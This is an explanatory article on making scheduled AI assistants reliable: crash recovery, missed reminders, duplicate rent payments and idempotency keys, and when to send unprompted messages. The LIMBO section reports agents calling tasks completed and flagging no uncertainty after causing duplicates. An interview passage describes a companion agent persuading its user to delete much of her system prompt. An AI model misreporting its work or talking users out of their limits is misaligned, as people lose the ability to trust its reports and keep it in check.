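The new reference number is an example of a wider problem with *replay*. Working out the current status from old log entries involves no model and gives the same answer each time. Workflow engines such as Temporal also rerun the task's program from the start, supplying the stored result for each step that had already finished. This works only if the program takes the same steps in the same order as before.

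A language model may not take the same steps when it is rerun after a crash. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that a second run samples a different output and that its tool calls may repeat effects in the outside world. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee the same output, according to Zheng and colleagues, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. *LogAct* adds that an agent has no fixed program to rerun, because the model chooses each step as it goes. If it paid the rent directly on the first run but emails the landlord first on the second, the results stored from the first run no longer match the steps of the second.

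The usual remedy is to store every reply from the model and the tools, and to reuse those replies during replay instead of calling the model and tools again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that labels each stored reply with a fingerprint of the entire request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools. The system reuses a reply only if the new request has the same fingerprint, so a prompt that contains the current time would never match on replay. In a strict mode, the system also compares the new run with the old one event by event and stops at the first difference.

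Stored replies cover only the steps that finished before the crash, and the model decides the remaining steps afresh. The assistant should therefore take important details from the task record and leave the model as little to decide as possible. For the rent payment, it can read the amount and account number from the record. For the medicine reminder, it can store the model's wording before sending it, so that a restart uses the same text unless a later check rewrites it.

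Jia and colleagues tested recovery from a log on 200 benchmark tasks and succeeded in killing a tool process partway through 197 of them. The system they tested, Logos, kept all 197 sessions going, while a comparison system that ran everything in one process lost them all. The difference is partly due to the test's rules, which forbade repeating an instruction after a failure, so a session that had to start again counted as lost. Logos also repeated 192 tool calls after recovery, which did no damage because the tools acted only on a simulated world. Jia and colleagues exclude payments from their guarantee because a system can record a payment but cannot take it back.

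### When the assistant has missed several runs

Suppose the assistant goes down on Monday evening and comes back at 3 pm on Thursday. It has missed the 8 am medicine reminder on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and all three are still recorded as pending. It could send all three, send only the latest or skip them all.

Running all three sends three messages within seconds, each telling the user to take a tablet. Most people would guess that something had gone wrong, but someone who is confused, or who trusts the assistant completely, might take three tablets.

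Running only the latest reminder can also be dangerous. The user may have taken Thursday's tablet at 8 am without a reminder, and may take another when the late reminder arrives. Even if they missed the 8 am dose, 3 pm may be too close to the next one. The right response to a late dose depends on the medicine, and the assistant has no basis for deciding it.

If the assistant silently skips all three reminders, it gives no dangerous instruction, but the user may have relied on them and missed three doses without noticing. It should skip the reminders but send a message explaining that it was offline from Monday evening, sent no medicine reminders in that time and doesn't know which tablets the user took. It can suggest asking a pharmacist about missed doses, but it should not say "take your tablet now".

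The same outage calls for different treatment of the other tasks:

| Task | After a missed run | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | Run it once if the record shows no payment and the run has not expired | The user still owes the money |
| Medicine | Skip, and report the gap | A late dose may do harm |
| Exercise | Skip | Saturday's encouragement is useless on Tuesday |
| Partner's birthday | Run it if the date is still ahead | The user can still plan something |

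After a two-month outage, the user may owe two rent payments, but the permission allows only one per calendar month, so the assistant has to ask about the second.

Each task's definition should record the choice, because there may be nobody around to ask after an outage. The choice also matters when nothing has crashed. By default, Springdrift limits itself to 20 self-started work cycles and 500,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) an hour, and skips scheduled jobs for the rest of the hour once it reaches either limit. Such limits prevent runaway costs, but a medicine reminder should have priority over a weather check when the allowance runs low.

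### The check just before a task runs

A scheduled run can be wrong even if it is on time, so the worker must do the run-time check immediately before it stores the intended action, and repeat the check if the user's approval arrives hours later.

Checking for expiry is easy because code only has to compare the current time with the expiry times of the run, the task and the permission, and skip the run if any of them has passed.

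Cancellation is almost as easy to handle if the user cancelled the task through the app. The worker reads the task's status again before acting, in case it has changed since the scheduler queued the run. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companion software, found this check in the code of an assistant called GAIA. The worker can also look for a hold on messages to a user in distress in the same read, provided the hold is in durable storage too.

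But a status check catches only cancellations that were recorded. If the user writes "I'm out of the flat on Friday" in a chat, the status of the scheduled rent payment doesn't change, and the assistant still pays the rent on the 1st. To catch this, the assistant has to connect the remark about moving to a payment the user didn't mention.

*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can do this. It used timelines of 200 everyday events in which a need arises early and a chance to act on it comes at the end, with an average of more than 100 unrelated events in between. For example, someone runs out of oat milk and much later walks past a grocery shop. In one version of each timeline, something resolves the need before the end, such as the person buying milk elsewhere. An assistant that still suggests buying milk is acting on a need that no longer exists. A second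 language model judged each message and accepted sensible follow-ups to the change, so an assistant could pass without staying silent.

Their system, ProMemAgent, links each new event to any earlier fact that it changes. In 72% of the timelines with a settled need, it retrieved both the event that created the need and the one that settled it. Without the links, that fell to 38%. The system still found the original need, such as the user wanting milk, as often as before, but it often missed the event that settled it, such as the purchase. It also sent unnecessary messages in 14.7% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, up from 4.3% with the links. Those cases also include timelines in which no need arose or the user had no chance to act.

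Giving a model the whole history worked less well. GPT-5.4 had all 200 events in its context and still sent unnecessary messages in 24% of those cases. This suggests that pasting recent conversations into the prompt at 9 am is a weak run-time check. It seems better to attach new information to the task as soon as the user provides it. For example, when the user mentions leaving the flat, the assistant can add a note to the rent task, and the worker will find the note on the 1st.

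These results have caveats, since language models wrote most of the scenarios, with people checking them, and the researchers trained ProMemAgent on part of the same collection. Checking a scheduled task should be easier than what ProMemAgent does, because the task's purpose is stored, whereas ProMemAgent has to infer what the user wants. But finding the event that made the task unnecessary is still difficult, and even ProMemAgent failed to retrieve all the information it needed in 28% of the relevant cases.

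A note that the model attaches may also be wrong. "I'm out of the flat on Friday" could mean a day trip rather than moving out. If a note is doubtful, the worker should ask the user a few days before the rent is due. Similarly, if the user makes a remark such as "the doctor took me off those tablets", the worker should hold back the usual medicine reminder and ask whether the user still wants them.

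### Noticing that the assistant has stopped

None of these checks run if the scheduler has stopped, and a stopped scheduler, unlike a failed task, leaves no entry in the log.

Helwig faced this problem with the hooks in his project, small programs that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Each hook writes a row to a database before it starts its work. Helwig calls these rows heartbeats, in the older engineering sense of a regular sign of life. At the start of every session, a health check raises an alarm if any hook that should have run has no row. The check uses fixed rules in code, so it doesn't rely on a faulty model to report its own health.

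Over two months the hooks ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. Helwig reports that every failure left a record, but his count would not include a failure that left none. He acknowledges that a hook can crash before it writes its row, that the database storing the rows can fail, and that a problem that starts during a session goes unnoticed until the next session begins.

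The last of these is the most serious for a personal assistant, which may run for weeks without anyone opening a session. Springdrift lists overdue jobs in the model's context at every cycle, which helps if one job is stuck but not if the cycles have stopped. Its supervisors restart processes that crash, but a process can also keep running without doing any work.

The alarm therefore has to come from outside the assistant. A small service on a different machine can check for a signal from the assistant after every wake-up and alert the user if none arrives for, say, 90 minutes (three half-hourly wake-ups). The alert should use a route that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as a text message. The assistant also has to send the signal when it deliberately skips a wake-up, for example at night, or the service will raise a false alarm.

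If the timer sends the signal, the signal shows only that the timer works. The model may still be unreachable, or the messaging account may be logged out. A better test runs the whole path once a day, from the timer through the model to a test message that reaches the monitoring service. A separate program can also search the task record for runs still marked "waiting" after their due time, which would reveal a missed medicine reminder within minutes.

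Helwig's rule is that every alarm must call for something the reader can do. His check retries once before raising an alarm, in case the model server is only slow to start. "Scheduler error 14" would not help the person in the example. "Your assistant has been offline since 7 pm and will not remind you about your tablet tomorrow" would, because they would know to set an alarm on their phone, which they should have anyway for a medicine that matters.

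## Recovering when an action may already have happened

At 9:00:04 on 1 March, the assistant asks the bank to pay $900 to the landlord. After thirty seconds without a reply, the program stops waiting, which programmers call a timeout. The payment is now in doubt, just as it would be if the worker had crashed after sending the request.

When an assistant asks a bank to make a payment and gets no reply, it can't tell which of three things happened. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case no money has moved. The bank may have paid, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in transit, perhaps in a queue inside the bank, and the payment will go through later. Even an error message may not show whether the bank paid. *Advanced error handling*, by the payment company Stripe, advises programmers to treat error 500, a general server failure, as an unknown outcome, because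 the server may have carried out the operation before it failed.

The user wants *exactly-once execution*, which here means exactly one rent payment. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, from Amazon Web Services, explains that a program can easily act at most once, by never repeating a request, or at least once, by repeating the request until it gets a confirmation, but that guaranteeing both is much harder.

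### Six ways to respond to a timeout

The table shows how many payments the landlord ends up with.

| Response | Request got lost | Reply got lost | Request still in flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Read back, retry if the payment is missing | 1 | 1, or 2 if the bank's list is out of date | 2 |
| Wait, then read back and retry if it is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 if the wait was long enough, otherwise 2 |
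| Repeat with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a person | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

Sometimes it is sensible not to retry an action that may already have happened. AWS's sample code for long-running workflows turns off retries for charging a card but allows them for a harmless database update. The drawback is that if a rent payment failed the first time, it may never be made.

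Reading back means checking the bank's list of payments before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that wraps an agent's tool calls and makes this check before allowing a retry. The program caused far fewer duplicates than retrying blindly. But a payment can be missing from the list because the list lags behind or the request hasn't finished.

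Asking the user has the same weakness if they only look at the same list. They could open the banking app, see no payment and pay by hand, and then the original request could go through as well. The assistant should tell them that the payment may still be on its way. The bank's staff may be able to find a pending request, and perhaps cancel it.

### Why checking first can still lead to two payments

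A better model can't always solve this by checking more carefully. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026), a preprint from a Microsoft researcher, proves this limit for services that don't accept idempotency keys.

Suppose the assistant always gets the rent paid within 30 minutes of a timeout if the original request was lost. To do that, it must send another request within those 30 minutes.

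Suppose instead that the original request is stuck and will run after 40 minutes, and that the bank's list shows new payments two minutes late. However often the assistant checks the list, it finds no payment, just as it would if the request had been lost. Because it has the same information in both cases, it sends another request within 30 minutes here too. At 40 minutes the original also goes through, and the landlord has received $1,800 in total.

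The same argument works for any deadline. If the assistant always finishes within time T when the request is lost, and the list lags by λ, then any request that stays in flight longer than T + λ produces a duplicate. The proof's only assumption about the assistant's decisions is that they depend solely on what it can observe.

An assistant can avoid the duplicate payment by not promising to finish every task. For example, it can leave some payments unresolved. It can also wait, if the bank guarantees that a request will take effect within some time limit or not at all. Once that limit and the list's delay in showing new payments have both passed, a payment missing from the list didn't happen. But Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

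*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a follow-up on retry decisions, treats a retry as justified only if a key protects it or the assistant has authoritative evidence that the original attempt has ended, had no effect and can't take effect later. The same standard should apply before a payment in the task record is changed from "in doubt" to "failed".

### How idempotency keys solve the problem

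Before first attempting a payment, the assistant generates a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, and stores it with a record of the intended payment. It then sends the key with the request, and the bank stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives later, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again.

Li's second proposition is that an assistant acts exactly once if it repeats a request with the same key until it gets an answer, provided the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any still in flight or delivered twice, so at most one can move money. Repeating the request until the bank answers ensures that one does.

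Real services don't always meet those conditions, partly because keys can expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes, and Amazon Pay stores them indefinitely. Once a service has removed a key, the same request can start a new payment. An assistant that goes down on Monday evening and comes back on Thursday can't safely repeat Monday's request to Stripe, even with the right key. With each key, the assistant should store the time of the first attempt and how long the service keeps the key.

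Retrying may also never reveal whether the action happened. Stripe stores a 500 error like any other result, so every repeat with that key returns the same error. The repeats do no harm, but the assistant still has to look up the payment to learn what happened. If it hasn't found out after 24 hours, Stripe advises it to stop retrying with either the old key or a new one, and to contact support if its records don't show what happened.

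Many services don't support idempotency keys. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a common format for the web, but as of October it was still a draft. They warn that a program can't rely on a key unless the server is known to support keys. They list PayPal, Square and Open Banking among the services that use some form of key, so there is a good chance that a rent payment can have one.

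Program code should create the key, because models sometimes change it, as in the coding-agent test described earlier. Li found the same problem with timeouts. In two cases the model generated a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. None of the 432 repeated requests that used the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate, because a key added later can't protect a request sent without one.

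Even the wording around a key can mislead a model. *RetryBench* gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and a second, useless one. Luna repeated the request with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. This was a small test, and the researchers picked the wording. The model doesn't need to handle the key at all, because code can generate one random key for the March run and attach it to every attempt.

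### How agents behaved in LIMBO

Li tested agents in LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents do office tasks, such as billing three customers and notifying the finance team. At a chosen moment the sandbox makes one action go wrong in one of twelve ways. Some leave the outcome unclear, such as a timeout before or after the service has acted, a misleading 500 error, or a batch that stops halfway. Others are plain failures, such as an outage or a rate limit. The agent can read back from most services, wait on a simulated clock, ask a human operator, or finish with a report that lists any actions it is unsure about.

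The sandbox keeps a ledger of every effect that took place, and the grading uses this ledger, not the agent's report or another model's opinion. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most episodes ran in a minimal program that only passes tool calls back and forth, and some ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

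These are the duplicate rates for the six models that Li classes as frontier models:

| What happened | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service acted and its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted but returned an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| The request was still in flight | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

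These rates come from episodes in which Li caused the failure on purpose, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in normal use. In episodes without a failure, the agents duplicated no actions.

The 0.5% figure shows that strong models don't treat a timeout as proof of failure. They nearly always check whether the action took effect before acting again, find that it did, and move on. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of these cases and in 47% of those with a misleading error.

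The same habit fails when the request is still in flight. In 297 episodes the agent resent the action within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those ended in a duplicate. In another 123 episodes the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Almost all of these agents were using a service whose list lagged, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. They should have counted from when the original request took effect, but they couldn't know when that was. Across models, the rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent did not resend the action, about 1% failed.

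Double delivery is different because the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%, which suggests that the score mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's services lack keys.

Agents also caused fewer duplicates when they had no list to check than when they had a misleading one. With no list, frontier models asked the operator in 87% of cases and caused duplicates in 13%. With a misleading list, they relied on it and caused duplicates in about 30%.

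### What reduced the duplicates

In LIMBO's normal setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. Li reran four of the models with keys available everywhere. With no other change, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents attached a key on their own in 98% of episodes. When Li added the guard, a small program that attaches keys automatically, 99% of tasks ended with every action done exactly once.

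Without keys, the guard did little for strong models and made one of them, GPT-6 Sol, worse. Once GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would check before any repeat, it asked the operator in 3% of episodes with requests in flight, down from 12%. Duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect requests in flight either. Retries built into the network software did even more harm, cutting the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they repeat a request before the model receives any sign of a failure. Developers should switch these retries off for any action that has no key.

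The choice of harness made almost no difference. Duplicate rates were 27%, 29% and 30% in the three production harnesses and 26% in the minimal program.

Waiting worked well if the delay was short and known. When requests always took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before reading back got 99% of episodes right, while waiting 60 seconds got only 43%. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a five-minute wait succeeded in 67% of episodes and a one-hour wait in 84%. Keys with the guard reached 94% in a fraction of the time. Delay matters less for rent than for the office tasks in LIMBO, since few landlords care whether the money arrives at 9 am or noon, so a personal assistant can often wait for hours. But unless the bank publishes a maximum delay, the assistant can't be sure it has waited long enough.

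### What the agents reported, and what LIMBO leaves open

In 90% of the 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An agent can make such a report honestly, because a double delivery gives it no sign of trouble and a request in flight may take effect after it has finished. But after a timeout, the agent had good reason to list the action as uncertain and usually didn't.

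"Rent paid" is therefore weak evidence to the user that the assistant paid only once. A separate program should compare the bank's list of payments with the task record a few hours later and again the next day, and alert the user if it finds two payments for one run.

LIMBO probably makes the agents look more careful than they would be in a user's home. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which few people would add to a request like "pay my rent on the 1st". When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for failures that a read-back could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight. Weaker models accounted for most of the first increase, while frontier models went from 4% to 7%.

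The services are simulated, and Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages would differ at a real bank. The operator also always tells the truth and answers within 15 simulated minutes, which a real user can't always do, for example on a plane. Li planned the main experiment in advance but added the tests of waiting, keys everywhere and the missing sentence later, so somebody else needs to repeat them. The two propositions don't depend on any of this, because they follow from the definitions.

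### Why a refund doesn't undo a payment

If the landlord has received two payments, the assistant might ask for one back. Programmers call this a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting software systems, gives the example of a company that sends a customer a letter in error, then calls to ask the customer to ignore it. The customer has still received the letter, just as a reversed bank transfer leaves two transfers on record even though the balance is back where it was.

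A refund may also come too late. If the second $900 leaves the account on Monday and the landlord returns it on Thursday, the user may by then have had a card refused in a supermarket and paid an overdraft fee, neither of which the refund covers. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Messages are even harder to compensate for. If the assistant emails the landlord twice about a broken boiler, apologizing means sending a third email. If it sends a medicine reminder twice, a correction may arrive after the user has taken a second tablet. Agents don't seem to take extra care with actions they can't undo. Li found that after an unclear failure, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking first in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

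It helps to word messages so that they do no harm if they arrive twice. "Reminder for your 8 am tablet on Thursday 4 March. If you have already taken it, don't take another" is safer than "Time to take your tablet", because a second copy clearly refers to the same dose.

A compensating action can also fail or rest on a false belief. If the assistant asks the landlord to refund a duplicate payment that never happened, the landlord may return the only payment, leaving the rent unpaid. The assistant should first confirm that there were two payments. It then needs permission, because the user's January agreement covers paying the landlord but not asking for money back. Since a refund request affects another person, the assistant should normally prepare it and let the user decide whether to send it.

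### Blocking automatic replay

An assistant can also refuse to repeat any action whose outcome it doesn't know. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program layer that sits between an agent and the outside world and enforces this rule in code.

The layer handles each external action in three stages. First, it checks the permission, reserves one use of it and stores the intended action, all in a single database transaction, so that either both the reservation and the intended action are saved to disk or neither is. It then checks the permission again and sends the request. Finally, it records the outcome as done, failed or unknown.

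After a crash, the layer cancels a stored action and releases the permission only if it can prove it had not begun sending the request. Otherwise, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request. In Zhang's design, a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process never counts as evidence that nothing happened.

The reserved permission is a second safeguard against repeating an action. When an action's outcome is unknown, the layer counts it as one use of the permission. The rent permission allows one payment per calendar month, so if the outcome of March's payment is unknown, a worker that mistakenly tried to pay again that month would not have permission.

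An action whose outcome is unknown stays blocked until the layer obtains evidence from the service, such as a receipt it can look up with a stored reference. A developer has to write that lookup for each service in advance. If there isn't one, the task is marked "needs attention" and waits for a person. Zhang doesn't claim exactly-once execution. The system never reverses an action by itself, and any reversal would be a new action with its own permission and log entries.

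In Zhang's tests, Agent libOS handled all six crash points correctly, as checked against a separate ledger of what the service had received. Twelve longer runs with a real model also produced no duplicate requests. The tests were small, were run by the system's developer, and used one model and mostly local stand-ins for real services.

The rule is a good default for emails and for any payment without a key. It seems too strict for a bank that honours keys, since repeating the request with the same key is safe within the window and is what Stripe recommends. *RetryBench* also points out that an agent that always leaves the matter unresolved never causes a duplicate, but fails to finish tasks it could have completed safely. A count of duplicates would miss these failures, which for rent could mean a late fee.

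### When nobody answers

A "needs attention" status helps only if somebody responds to it. If the request times out while the user is in hospital, the assistant may have no key, no reliable list and no answer for a week. In one version of LIMBO the operator never replied, and the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator did reply, so the lack of an answer doesn't seem to have made agents more likely to resend.

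Li's first proposition means that, without a key or a time limit, no program can rule out both a missed payment and a double one. The user should therefore decide, when setting up the task, which mistake is worse. Most people would rather pay rent late than pay it twice and lose $900 they may need for food, though someone facing eviction might choose differently. A second birthday reminder does no harm, so the assistant can resend it. The Saturday encouragement isn't worth repeating. The medicine reminder is safe to resend only if its wording rules out a second dose and it isn't yet too late for that day's tablet.

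The assistant should store this choice in the task record and keep the run marked "in doubt" until it has evidence of what happened, even after the run's expiry date. April's rent is a separate run and can go ahead as usual. Meanwhile, the assistant should tell the user what it knows, through a second channel if the first gets no reply. It could say, "I asked your bank to pay the March rent at 9 am and got no answer. The payment may have gone through, or it may still go through. Please check with the bank before you pay it yourself."

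| Does the service accept keys? | Can the assistant read the effect back? | If a person is reachable | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, and the first attempt carried a key that is still valid | Yes or no | Repeat with the same key and the same details, without asking. If the service keeps returning an error, look the action up or ask | Do the same, but stop when the key expires and follow the rows below |
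| No, or the key has expired | Yes, and the service publishes a limit on how long requests stay in flight | Wait until the limit and the list's lag have passed, read back, and retry only if the effect is missing | Do the same |
| No, or the key has expired | Yes, but with no known limit | Read back. If the effect is missing, ask the person to check with the service | Keep reading back and reporting. Resend only if the user chose in advance to risk a duplicate |
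| No, or the key has expired | No | Ask the person to check with the service or the recipient | Leave the action in doubt and report it. Resend only if the user chose in advance to risk a duplicate |

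## Deciding whether to send an unprompted message

The encouragement to go for a run is due at 10 am on Saturday. The user may not want it that morning, even though they asked for it in January, the task hasn't expired, and a crash won't make the assistant send it twice.

### Weighing benefit against interruption

The usual rule for deciding whether to send an unprompted message goes back to Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. According to Yang's *Proactive AI* (2026), Horvitz argued that software should weigh the costs and benefits of stepping in, and consider where the user's attention is and how uncertain the software is about the user's goals. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of research on always-on assistants such as smart glasses, reduces this to the condition that the assistant should step in if and only if the expected benefit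 of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting.

Suppose, for illustration, that the exercise message is worth +5 to the user if it is welcome and −2 if it isn't, and silence is worth 0. If p is the probability that the message is welcome, sending it has an expected value of 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2. That is above zero when p is more than 2/7, about 29%. Above that threshold, the assistant should send the message even if it is more likely to annoy than to please, because the gain from a welcome message is larger than the loss from an unwelcome one.

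The answer changes if an unwelcome message would do real harm. Suppose the user's running partner died on Thursday, and the harm from a cheerful message about running would be 50. The expected value is now 55p − 50, so the assistant should send the message only if p is above 10/11, about 91%. In general, with a benefit B and a harm C, the threshold is C/(B + C).

Usually the assistant doesn't know which kind of day it is. If it estimates a 70% chance that the message is welcome, the other 30% includes both mild annoyance and serious harm. With the values above, sending stops being worthwhile once the chance of serious harm reaches about 6%. An assistant that looks only at how often users like its messages would miss this risk.

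Silence isn't always worth 0 either. If a medicine reminder prevents a missed dose, its benefit might be 40, and if the harm from interrupting is 2, the threshold for sending drops to about 5%. The assistant can also wait. The birthday reminder comes a week early, so it's almost as useful if it arrives in the evening instead of during a meeting, but Saturday's encouragement is useless by Saturday night.

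### Why the values are hard to measure

Annoyance and missed exercise can't be measured in the same unit, and the assistant can observe little of either. It may know whether the user opened a message, replied or turned off notifications, but these are poor measures of whether the message was welcome. A user might read a message about exercise on the lock screen and go for a run without touching the phone, or reply out of guilt to a message they didn't want.

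Mobile health apps have a better method, which according to An is to randomise what happens at each possible moment for a prompt and measure the effect on a validated short-term outcome. For the exercise message, an app could write on some Saturdays and not on others, then compare how far people had walked or run by noon. But most messages from a personal assistant have no measurable outcome like a step count, so developers have no agreed measure of success to train a model on. Measuring the harm that matters most would also be unethical, because it would mean sending cheerful messages to grieving people.

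An also describes two lines of research that have developed almost without citing each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously worked out how much interruptions burden users, but had no software that could do much with the answer. Since 2024, others have built capable agents but have addressed only parts of that burden, such as the harm from a false alarm or the mental load on the user. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly includes the burden of interruption, and used an automated check on 131.5 hours of seeded labels to show that its metrics can distinguish between policies. This is a useful first step, but it doesn't establish that people would agree with the scores.

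A developer who has to choose these values can check how much the choice matters. If the harm from an unwelcome exercise message could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the threshold for sending it lies between 29% and 67%. A message with an 80% chance of being welcome is worth sending anywhere in that range. A 40% chance falls within the range, so that message could wait for a better moment or go into a weekly summary.

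### What counts as a reason to write

Developers also disagree about what benefit a message provides. *A Life of Its Own* examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects. Four were assistants, four were companions (which people use as a friend, partner or character), three were add-on components, and one was a system meant to be both an assistant and a companion.

The assistants are required to have something useful to say before they message the user. In Sentient, a model evaluates each suggestion based on its timing, the user's priorities and the assistant's earlier suggestions. GAIA's instructions restrict it to explicit reminders and tasks it is already tracking. If a user only mentions that they ought to run more, GAIA should remember this but not act on it.

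The companions could message users without having a task to do. In Miru's prompt, a long silence or an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting, and a long absence may signal coldness. N.E.K.O invites users to play small games. The researchers point out that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to be helpful, so declining it may feel like rejecting somebody.

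The researchers didn't test this, but their interviews make it plausible. They spoke to ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner. One had set the timer that woke her agent. After one wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had mentioned regretting not attending, and she was moved. She knew that "waking him up was programmed", but she felt the agent had chosen what to do next. Someone who sees a message as a partner's own choice will probably find it harder to refuse than someone who sees it as a notification. But these ten women are unusual users, and the researchers recruited all of them through one social media platform.

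The user scheduled the weekly exercise message in January for a practical purpose, but the model writes new text each week, so some messages may not serve it. "It's dry until noon if you fancy a run" helps the user exercise, whereas "I've missed our Saturdays" gives them a relationship with the assistant to maintain, which they didn't ask for. The instruction stored with the task should rule out messages that appeal to a relationship.

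### Limits that code can enforce

Since nobody can measure the values well, most systems rely on simpler limits. In some of the twelve projects, code can block a message the model proposes. Miru checks whether the user has recently been active, and N.E.K.O stops making contact after the user says goodbye. In others, the model decides alone. GAIA's prompt tells the model to end a background run without notifying the user if the run is no longer needed, but no code enforces this. The researchers read the code without running any of the systems, so they can't say how often such instructions fail.

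Quiet hours are the most familiar limit. Sentient holds notifications until quiet hours end, so everything held overnight can arrive at once at 8 am. The assistant should drop the messages that no longer matter before sending the rest.

A rate limit caps the number of messages an assistant can send in a given period. It should count messages from all tasks together, because ten tasks that each send one reasonable message still interrupt the user ten times. But under a shared cap of three messages a day, a weather alert, a news item and a birthday idea could use up the allowance before a medicine reminder is due. Reminders that the user depends on therefore need to be exempt from the cap.

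A refusal should also affect what the assistant does next, and the projects handle this very differently:

| System | What happens after the user says no | What the effect depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next game invitation comes after a longer wait | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become rarer and further apart | Code, once a model has decided that the reply was a refusal |
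| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | The model following its prompt |
| Miru (companion) | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | How the model later interprets that record |

Leon's effect lasts longest of those that code enforces, but a model might mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or miss a polite refusal. The researchers found no code in Miru that shows the user what the record contains. They recommend storing a refusal as a configured rule.

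Buttons avoid most of the guesswork. In the exercise message, a "Not today" button could mark the task as skipped for that day in the task record, and a "Stop these" button could cancel the task entirely. If the user ignores the message, the assistant has learned little. It could wait two weeks before sending the next message, then four weeks before another, and then ask once whether the user still wants them.

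Only the user should be able to loosen these limits, preferably in the settings rather than in conversation. One woman in the interviews said she had deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that govern the agent, at the agent's "strong suggestion". She reported no harm from this, but a limit offers little protection if the agent can talk its user out of it.

### Reconsidering a message before it goes out

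A message can also become wrong before it is sent. In an example from Yang, a user mentions a job interview the next day, and the assistant prepares a good-luck message for the morning. The user then writes that the interview is cancelled, but an ordinary timer would still send the message.

In Yang's design, before a due message is sent, a model reviews it again along with everything the user has written since. The model can confirm, rewrite, postpone or cancel the message, and code rejects any plan that doesn't give each due message exactly one of these decisions. If the user writes again while the model is working, which a check at the start of the run would miss, code discards the plan and the model starts over with the new message included.

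The design also handles short and long delays differently. If a message is due within seconds or minutes, the system stores its text. If it is due in hours or days, the system stores only a time and a reason to reconsider. When that time comes, the model decides whether to write a message. The exercise task suits the second method, because a message written in January could not account for the weather or the user's week at the time it was sent.

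Yang demonstrates this with a prototype and one illustrative conversation, in which the model makes the right choices. A real model may choose wrongly, as GPT-5.4 did when it sent needless messages in the ProMemAgent tests. Code can force the model to decide again, but it can't ensure that the model decides well.

### Designs that push towards contact

Some designs bias the model toward sending a message. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reprints the default instruction file from an April 2026 version of OpenClaw. The file lists four reasons to reach out: an important email, a calendar event less than two hours away, something interesting the assistant has found, and "It's been >8h since you said anything". The "you" in the last reason is the assistant, and how long it has been silent is no evidence that the user needs anything.

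The same file also lists reasons to stay quiet, such as when it is late at night, the user is busy or nothing is new since the last check. The two lists can conflict. After an uneventful day, the eight-hour item favours writing and the "nothing new" item favours silence, and the file doesn't give either one priority. The file's quiet period lasts nine hours, from 11 pm to 8 am, so an assistant that stays silent all night has a reason to write as soon as the period ends every morning, even if nothing is new.

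The file does state its aim as being "helpful without being annoying", and a user who hears nothing for days may wonder whether the assistant still works. The user can find out from a status page or an outside monitor, without being interrupted. OpenClaw also seems to have become more cautious since then. The version that *A Life of Its Own* examined has an optional recurring job with instructions to send no reply when there is nothing useful to do.

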